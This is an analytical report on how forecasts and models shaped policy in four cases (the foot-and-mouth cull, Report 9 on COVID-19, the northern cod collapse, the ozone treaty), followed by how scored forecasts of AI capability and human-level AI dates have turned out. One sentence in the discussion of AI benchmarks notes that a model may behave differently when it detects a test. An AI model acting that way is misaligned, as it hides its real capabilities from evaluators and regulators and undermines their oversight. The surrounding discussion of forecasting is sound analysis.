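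Several of the inputs were rough. The modellers estimated K from contacts that officials had traced during the epidemic, and it depended only on straight-line distance, with no allowance for hills, rivers or roads. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* suggests that this probably made the model less accurate for individual farms. The livestock census recorded each farm as a single point, so the program estimated which farms were neighbours from the position of the farmhouse and the area of the farm. The modellers fitted the seven remaining parameters separately in five regions. The susceptibility of cattle relative to sheep came out at 10.2 in Scotland and 0.7 in Wales, a difference so large that the parameter evidently reflected more than biology. Tildesley and colleagues attribute such differences partly to farming practices and partly to the way their equation handles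 large herds.

The UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic lasted seven months. Vets declared 2,026 farms infected, and officials culled livestock on those farms, on 250 suspected of infection and on 8,570 others as a precaution. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* puts the losses at £6.5 billion. Much of the precautionary culling was poorly targeted, falling mostly on small sheep farms although cattle farms were at higher risk. Later analyses suggest that perhaps only a few percent of the farms culled as a precaution were infected.

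Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, argue that the movement ban and the traditional killing of infected herds had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. Even if they are right, officials could not have known it on 27 March, because the effect of any measure takes at least one incubation period to appear (*Parallels, differences and lessons*). Case counts a few weeks later confirmed that the epidemic was shrinking but could not show why, because the ban, faster slaughter and several kinds of cull overlapped.

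The critics were mostly veterinary scientists. In *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006) complained of "a culling policy driven by unvalidated predictive models". Mansley and colleagues added that the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock counts and highly improbable assumptions about how infected herds give off virus.

The modellers answered with two tests. In the first, published in 2008, their model correctly predicted only 12 percent of the farms that reported infection. But two runs of the same model matched on only 13.5 percent, because chance plays such a large part in which farms catch the disease, so the model did about as well as one could expect if its account of the spread was right. This is decent evidence about transmission, but the dispute was about what would have happened without the cull.

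Their second test simulated exactly that. It counted every farm that lost its livestock, whether to infection or to precaution.

| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Average number of farms lost | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| No cull | 13,145 | 9,499 to 16,188 |
| Cull of those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 9,105 to 13,186 |
| Cull of a random selection | 10,413 | 8,504 to 11,796 |
| Cull of all | 9,223 | 7,525 to 11,040 |

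On average, culling neighbours saves farms even when officials choose the wrong neighbours. But the actual total, 10,598, lies inside all four ranges, so we cannot use it to determine which row is closest to the truth. The modellers had also fitted their parameters to an epidemic in which the cull took place. If the model overestimates how many infections came from short-range spread, it will also overestimate what the cull achieved, and a good match to the epidemic's curve would not reveal the error.

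Another defence of the cull is Tildesley and colleagues' conclusion that culling too little is much riskier than culling too much. In simulated outbreaks that began in Devon, culling on neighbouring farms cut the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469. In outbreaks that began in Surrey, where livestock are sparse, it raised the average loss from 30 farms to 32. This difference would be a good reason to cull under uncertainty, but the comparison counts only farms and leaves out tourism, the cost of disposal and the distress of people whose healthy animals died.

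Policymakers did not always hear about the uncertainty. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) compares how people described the models to different audiences. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under various control policies. In a scientific journal, modellers wrote more modestly that one could use the model to "explore the expected impact" of the alternatives. A minister who heard only King's version would have had little reason to prepare for the model being wrong.

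### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Ferguson's group at Imperial published Report 9, which compared ways of reducing deaths from COVID-19. The British government had been planning to slow the epidemic without trying to stop it. Report 9 helped persuade ministers to suppress the virus instead, and on 23 March the prime minister told people to stay at home.

The group had adapted its model, now called CovidSim, from one for pandemic influenza. It simulates individuals who meet at home, school, university and work and infect each other by chance. With no control measures and no change in behaviour, it projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Simple arithmetic gives a similar British figure. If 81 percent of 65 million people catch the virus, as the model projected, and 0.9 percent of those infected die, about 474,000 people die.

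Report 9 also examined "mitigation", which combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly. The group projected that this would roughly halve deaths but that demand for intensive-care beds would still reach at least eight times the supply. Hospitals would have been overwhelmed even if the projected demand was three times too high, so the case against mitigation did not depend on an accurate death count. The group explicitly left out the economic costs of suppression, so the report did not settle whether suppression was worthwhile.

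Many of CovidSim's 940 inputs were uncertain in March 2020. To measure how much this mattered, researchers later chose 19 influential inputs with advice from the Imperial team, gave each a plausible range, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression policies. Under the stricter policy, schools closed and social distancing began whenever weekly intensive care admissions passed 60, and both measures ended once admissions fell below 15. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths under this policy. The new runs averaged almost twice as many, and a few unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times Report 9's figure.

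Predicted deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs did, each measured relative to its average. Three inputs explained roughly half of the variance in predicted deaths: how well social distancing worked, how soon sick people began to isolate, and how long a newly infected person took to become infectious. The first two depend on how people and governments behave, which was much harder to learn from a laboratory or early data than the third, which is a property of the virus.

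Britain recorded more than 40,000 deaths by early June 2020, far above the 8,700 projected for the stricter policy. The comparison is rough because the government never followed that policy exactly. But neither set of 3,000 runs matched the recorded deaths well. The epidemic took off too slowly in both, so the virus had probably begun to spread in Britain earlier than the Imperial group assumed. Varying the 19 inputs could not correct the starting date, because it was not one of them.

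This error was visible within weeks, because hospitals reported deaths every day. The headline projection of 510,000 deaths can't be checked in the same way. It was conditional on people not changing their behaviour, and they changed it even before the government ordered them to, so there is no outcome from which to calculate a Brier score. The recorded deaths reflect both the severity of the epidemic and the effect of the restrictions, so a severe epidemic with very effective restrictions could have produced the same total as a milder one with less effective restrictions.

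Some parts of the projection can still be checked. Antibody surveys in 2020 gave a fatality rate close to the one the group had used, which makes the headline projection more believable. But the total also depended on how many people would have caught the virus if nobody had tried to avoid it, which no survey could measure.

Critics are therefore mistaken to call the model a failure by comparing its projection of 510,000 deaths with the actual toll, and defenders are mistaken to count the difference as lives saved by lockdown. The researchers who tested CovidSim make a narrower criticism, that a single number gave policymakers an incomplete picture of what the model could predict. They also defend the Imperial group, which never claimed that its settings would match the deaths of the following months. The group's main message was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing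 nothing would be disastrous.

### The collapse of northern cod

People had fished northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland for about five centuries before industrial trawlers destroyed the stock within a few decades. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, by Schijns, Froese and colleagues, says this happened under "a seemingly sophisticated management regime". Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977. Government scientists then estimated the size of the stock, usually every year, and ministers used the estimate to set a quota. The long-term aim was to catch a little under a fifth of the available fish each year. If the estimate was twice the true figure, a quota meant to take a fifth of the fish would take two fifths.

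The scientists used sequential population analysis, which estimates the past size of each year's generation of cod by adding together the fish that boats have caught since, an allowance for natural deaths, and the fish still alive. Catch records give an imperfect count of the fish caught. Nobody can count the fish still alive, so the scientists estimated their number from two indices of abundance. One was the catch rate of commercial trawlers (how much they caught for a given amount of fishing). The other was a yearly survey by research vessels, which fished in a standard way across the whole area.

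Trawler catch rates are a risky index of abundance because crews look for fish. If cod gather in a few dense shoals and crews know where to find them, catch rates can stay high while the stock shrinks. The assessments assumed that catch rates were proportional to abundance. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that they had varied with roughly the square root of abundance. In that case, when the stock falls to a quarter of its former size, the catch rate falls only to half, and a scientist who assumes proportionality will estimate the stock at twice its true size.

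When scientists overestimate how many fish are left, the percentage error is largest in the estimate for the current year, which determines the next quota. Suppose boats catch 200,000 cod from one age group in each of five years, and nothing else kills the fish. If 100,000 are then left, the group started at 1.1 million. Scientists misled by high catch rates believe that 300,000 are left, so they estimate that it started at 1.3 million. That estimate is only 18 percent too high, but their estimate of the current number is three times the true number. A later assessment will correct the error only after boats have failed to find the extra 200,000 fish.

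Fisheries scientists call it a retrospective pattern when successive assessments keep revising the estimate for the same past year in the same direction. Random errors would lead to upward revisions about as often as downward ones, so a run of downward revisions means the current estimate is probably too high as well. The pattern does not show by how much, and it takes several years of assessments to become clear.

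*Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) traces the revisions to population estimates for northern cod. Scientists lowered their estimates in 1984 and 1985, after changing how they used the catch rates. An unusually high survey result in 1986 sharply raised the 1987 assessment, but scientists lowered their estimates again in September 1988 and January 1989. Later assessments put the population far below what scientists had believed in 1991 and 1992.

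Ministers did not always act on the revised estimates. In 1989 the scientists' new estimate implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 to spare the industry a sudden cut. On 2 July 1992 a later fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned commercial fishing for northern cod. Tens of thousands of people lost their work, and *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) calls the ban "a terrible shock" to Newfoundlanders. The government at first expected the closure to last two years but did not formally end it until 2024.

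In 1986 a working paper for the department's own reviewers warned that the assessments had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s because of how they treated catch rates. Inshore fishermen, who used traps and nets near the coast, reported that their catch rates fell by 40 percent for traps and 75 percent for gillnets between 1980 and 1991 (Hutchings and Ferguson 2000, *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*). Trawler catch rates, meanwhile, rose from 1988 to 1990 as the stock declined.

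These warnings were less clear at the time. According to Murphy and Shelton, the 1986 paper was wrong about the years it examined most closely, because later estimates show that the stock grew until 1985. Inshore catches also improved for a time after 1985. Scientists in 1987 had conflicting evidence, and some of the most reassuring evidence came from the research survey.

Researchers still disagree about how far the trawler data was to blame. Hutchings and Myers considered reliance on it one of the two main causes of the overfishing. Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the fisheries department that had made the assessments, replied that Hutchings and Myers had tested a relationship the assessments never used. They found no sign of a square-root relationship in the data the scientists did use, and they blamed the 1986 survey for the inflated 1987 estimate. They accepted that trawlers kept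 their catch rates high at the end by fishing dense shoals. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, later concluded that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but that the assumption of proportionality was not a significant factor in the collapse.

Shelton concludes that one equation was not to blame, but that doesn't rule out faults in the rest of the system. A chance shortage of young fish is not a convincing explanation either. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six collapsed Canadian cod stocks and found no shortage of young fish in the years that mattered, even though their method would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 percent. The accusation that politics influenced the science is harder to test. Murphy and Shelton reject it angrily, while Hutchings (2022),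 in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, still finds the questions it raises troubling.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. On 16 September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1999. The signatories were acting largely on a forecast, because nobody had yet shown that CFCs were causing damage on the scale the treaty was meant to prevent.

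The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had published the basic theory in 1974. CFCs last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Modellers combined these reactions with dozens of others to calculate how much ozone the world would eventually lose.

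Scientists had poor estimates of the speeds of many reactions, so the projections changed with each new laboratory measurement. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at about 7 percent in 1976, more than 16 percent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. CFC manufacturers argued that such unstable estimates were a poor basis for regulation, and the drop after 1979 favoured their case.

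In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted anything like it. A satellite had also recorded very low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as possible errors. The British scientists noticed the fall because they had a simple instrument on the ground and records going back to the 1950s.

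The models missed the ozone hole because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surface of their particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Varying every reaction speed in the models would not have revealed the hole. In August and September 1987, research aircraft gathered the decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible, but it came too late for the negotiators to use.

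The limits set by the Montreal Protocol in 1987 were much too weak. If they had stayed in place, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into the twenty-first century. But the negotiators had written the treaty so that governments could change it. Article 6 requires governments to assess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Article 2 lets them adjust the limits on substances already in the treaty, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a qualified majority. An adjustment binds every member without new ratification. Adding a substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

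The parties to the Montreal Protocol soon used both procedures. In London in 1990 they agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries had until 2010. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

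Scientists at monitoring stations, who needed no one's permission to sample the air, also detected a later violation of the ban. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Admirers of the Montreal Protocol often cite it as proof that governments can regulate ahead of the evidence. It is a good example, but the conditions were favourable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and tighter limits threatened them less once they expected to have substitutes to sell. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, giving them a reason to join. A review clause like the treaty's would probably have achieved less in an industry with thousands of producers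 and no substitute.

### Which errors were affordable

| Case | When the error could be seen | What could be undone | Independent data | Duty to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth | Weeks for case numbers; the cull's effect is still in dispute | The rule, but not the killing | Laboratory and blood tests, mostly afterwards | No fixed schedule, though the government relaxed the cull within a month |
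| Report 9 | Weeks for deaths; never for the headline projection | Restrictions, but not deaths or lost schooling | Hospital records and antibody surveys | Ministers had to review England's lockdown rules every three weeks |
| Northern cod | Several years | The quota, but the stock took decades to recover | Research surveys, which misled in 1986 | Regular assessments, but ministers could set higher quotas |
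| Ozone | About a decade after the first warnings | Slowly, because CFCs persist for decades | Ground stations, satellites and aircraft | Every four years at most, with binding adjustments |

Fast feedback made the worst errors of Report 9 fairly harmless. Once hospitals were reporting deaths every day, nobody had to rely on a simulation that started the epidemic too late. With cod, it took several fishing seasons to lower an inflated estimate. Boats fished under the wrong quota in each of those seasons, and the damage could not easily be repaired.

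Ozone fits this account less well. The feedback was slow and the damage lasts for generations, yet the error was tolerable. Governments had started to cut ozone-depleting chemicals before the damage was severe everywhere, and they tightened the limits quickly once they had the measurements. The cod assessments were more frequent than the ozone ones, but ministers had no obligation to follow a revised estimate when doing so was painful.

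Independent data mattered in every case, but it was not always correct. The cod survey did not share the trawlers' bias, yet it still produced the anomalous result of 1986, when the trawler index was steadier. Having two sources with different weaknesses helped only if someone investigated when they disagreed.

Four cases cannot show how much each of these conditions matters. There are as many conditions as cases, so many different explanations would fit, which is the identification problem again. The cases are also famous, and famous cases tend to have dramatic endings, while models that were slightly wrong and did no harm are rarely written about. But a single case can refute a claim that something always holds. The cod case shows that frequent review does not guarantee a safe rule, and the ozone treaty shows that a rule can succeed although its models missed the main danger.

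With AI, as in 2001, companies and governments apply several safeguards at once, so a period without disaster will not show which of them worked. Researchers do have an advantage over the vets, because they can switch off one safeguard in a laboratory and rerun the same test. They cannot do that for criminals' behaviour or a law's effects on a whole industry.

As with the headline projection of Report 9, a forecast of AI harm can become impossible to check once governments have acted on it. During the pandemic, though, ministers could see how hospital admissions and deaths changed after they imposed restrictions. For the gravest AI harms, there may be no smaller, more frequent harm that governments could count daily.

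The cod fishery is the closest parallel for capability forecasts. AI developers produce many of the test results, and they get better at raising scores just as trawler crews got better at finding fish. A rising score may exaggerate progress in real work. It can also understate progress if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Unlike the cod of 1986, an AI model can be measured again later if its developer keeps it and gives outsiders access.

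The AI Act's compute threshold resembles the limits in the Montreal Protocol, because officials can revise it without a new law. But a tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, while the same amount of computation produces increasingly capable models, so the threshold needs revision even if the original forecast was right. Air samples can reveal unreported CFC emissions, but regulators have no equivalent way to detect a developer that under-reports its computation. Companies also cannot recall models that others have already downloaded, though they can withdraw those that run only on their own servers.

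## How scored forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Many forecasts of AI capability can be checked, unlike the headline projection of Report 9, which can never be scored. For example, a 2022 forecast of the best score on a published test in 2025 can be compared with the actual score, which government action is unlikely to have changed in the meantime. Results are now available for several sets of such forecasts.

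### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Participants answered 172 questions about periods ranging from the next few years to the rest of the century, and tried to change each other's minds.

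By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
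| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every row of the table. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating the outcomes as independent would overstate the error, because the superforecasters' figures would then imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

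The gap between the groups could still have mattered to a regulator. If a precaution was worth taking only when the probability was above 5 percent, the experts' Olympiad forecast would have justified it, but the superforecasters' would not.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their AI results do not show that they were better forecasters overall.

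Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both kinds of question, which leaves experts little room to do better.

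Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose long-term views deserve more trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on those questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore supports neither people who fear an AI catastrophe nor those who think the fear absurd. Judging the next three years and the next seventy-five may be different skills, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection.

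The next batch of questions will be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

### Later questions about test scores

Forecasters made the same kind of error before 2022. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computation and the number of relevant publications.

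He measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, which is positive when a forecast gives the true value more probability than an even spread over the whole range would. About 70 percent of the final forecasts met this low standard. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of the same numerical type, so the forecasters knew something about AI, but apparently less than they knew about other subjects.

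In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

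The apparent error of almost five years comes from a section with only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the leading models had each solved one of them when the panel answered, and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, so they were too cautious by about three. That is a real miss, but it is weak evidence of how many years they were behind.

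The panel's forecasts of time horizons, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, also look too low. They were for horizons at an 80 percent success rate, which are much shorter than those at the usual 50 percent. The best model at the time had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That figure already exceeded the public's forecast, and nearly eight months remained in which new models could exceed the other two.

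In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more cautious than experts about AI progress. That order was reversed when the institute asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

A group that expected very fast AI progress was better at forecasting benchmark results. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, to predict AI progress in 2025. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

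| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

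The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24 percent early in the survey. The same model raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7 percent, but the forecasters' prediction of 88 percent for that test was too high. Epoch AI had run many models on the test and found that only 87 percent of its problems had been solved by at least one of them. To reach 88 percent, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

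Forecasters most clearly underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because doing so would attract scrutiny. They misjudged what companies would disclose as much as what models could do.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but both groups were about equally accurate. They disagreed about 2030 partly because they disagreed about how much benchmarks matter. Someone can predict every score correctly and still believe that human-level machines are decades away, because the tests leave out most of what makes real work hard.

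### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, the leading AI company automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The group included dated numbers so that readers could check them.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of developments with the pace the scenario predicted. For example, if a development that the scenario places twelve months ahead takes eighteen, the actual pace is about 67 percent of the predicted one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 65 percent.

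The individual grades varied widely. The group had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 numerical predictions have a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computation, which had grown mostly as expected. To keep computation from dominating, the group preferred to average by category, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. That choice is reasonable, especially since it made the group's own scenario look worse. Still, a single percentage suggests more precision than 15 overlapping predictions can support.

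The AI Futures Project graded itself again in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90 percent and uses 75 percent for its calculations. Part of the improvement may come from the removal of older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so that the large miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer lowered the average. The group also acknowledged some failures that have no percentage score. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that.

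A pace of 65 or 75 percent would be a poor result for a central forecast, but AI 2027 was not quite one. When it was published, one of its writers explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author considered 2027 the single most likely year but had a later median, and that readers could think of the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Events should move more slowly than such a scenario about four times in five. Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway, and a legislator who did so would have prepared for the wrong year with too much confidence.

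In 2021, the same lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had forecast the years to 2026, and he placed some events too late rather than too early. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. Another forecast of fast progress, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions, rating three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly released models would fade.

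The AI Futures Project has repeatedly moved its forecast dates, both later and earlier. Its timelines lengthened during 2025, and that December a new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI coding tools had improved faster than they expected in the previous few months.

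The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given such an acceleration less than a 4 percent chance, even under their fastest set of assumptions. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

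Naam reached a very different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. On real research work, models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that AI 2027 overestimated the length of tasks models could complete at that rate by more than a hundredfold. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November revision went in the right direction but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

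METR and Naam could both be right, because AI that does many short tasks well can speed up a laboratory even if it still fails at long ones. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, since the acceleration figure is METR's judgement of confidential information, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. A forecast that only insiders can check is a poor basis for a public rule, even if the insiders are honest.

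### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work get far more attention than forecasts of test scores, but they can't be scored yet because none of the predicted dates has arrived. We can only track how those dates change. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on definitions like Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" general AI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

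Surveys of AI researchers have moved the same way. Katja Grace led the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues had in early 2026. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents had answered it in 2023, so they did not know about the models that produced the results above.

| Milestone | Median answer in 2022 | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (machines outperform humans at every task) | 2060 | 2047 |
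| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

A shift of 13 or 48 years in a single year makes both dates hard to trust. In the cod assessments, too, a run of revisions in one direction was a sign that the latest estimate might still be off. The shift toward earlier dates is more striking because each year that passes without human-level AI should by itself push an estimate slightly later.

The 69-year gap between the two milestones is even stranger. Sarma and colleagues say this is because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but 69 years is a long time for employers to put off using machines that outperform their staff at everything. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since "every task" may make people think of a clever computer, while "full automation of labor" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and judges. Even when the definition stays the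 same, framing the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

These surveys are still useful because they reach far more researchers than a tournament does, repeat the same questions, and show that people who build AI disagree widely about where it is going. But they cannot supply a date precise enough to write into a law. A legislator who wanted rules in place ten years before human-level AI would need them by 2037 under one wording of the survey question and by 2106 under the other.

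The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of its panel used a more exact definition. The AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

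The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it assumes the system arrives before 2100. On that assumption, experts put the chance of arrival at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that it arrives before 2100 gives overall chances of about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Experts therefore think arrival becomes more likely than not at some point between those years.

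The question also asks people to predict the panel's future opinion, which is slightly different from predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the report that launched the panel after readers noticed an error in how it presented a question of this kind, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A busy official who reads only the headline can also misread such a question.

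### From test scores to effects in the world

The people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 predicted benchmark results better than almost everything else. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure that was a few months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one would have raised the forecast to about $19 billion at most. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

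Their forecasts of danger were mixed in accuracy. OpenAI rated its models on several kinds of risk, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and both did. The median forecaster gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but that rating rose too. Many had correctly doubted that models could invent new kinds of threat, but overlooked that a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Experts have made a similar mistake in forecasting when models would acquire skills in virology.

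These outcomes depended on OpenAI's own classification and involved no actual harm. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. When a company both builds the model and decides what counts as dangerous, a forecaster has to predict the company's judgement as well as the technology. A regulator who used the rating to trigger safety rules would have the same problem.

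The benchmark results avoid this difficulty, but there are few of them. The 2022 tournament, the expert panel and the AI Digest survey together supply only 11 of the results described here, all for similar language models within about four years. If AI progress had slowed in 2024, most of the 11 would have come out lower together, and the superforecasters' cautious 2022 forecasts might now look accurate.

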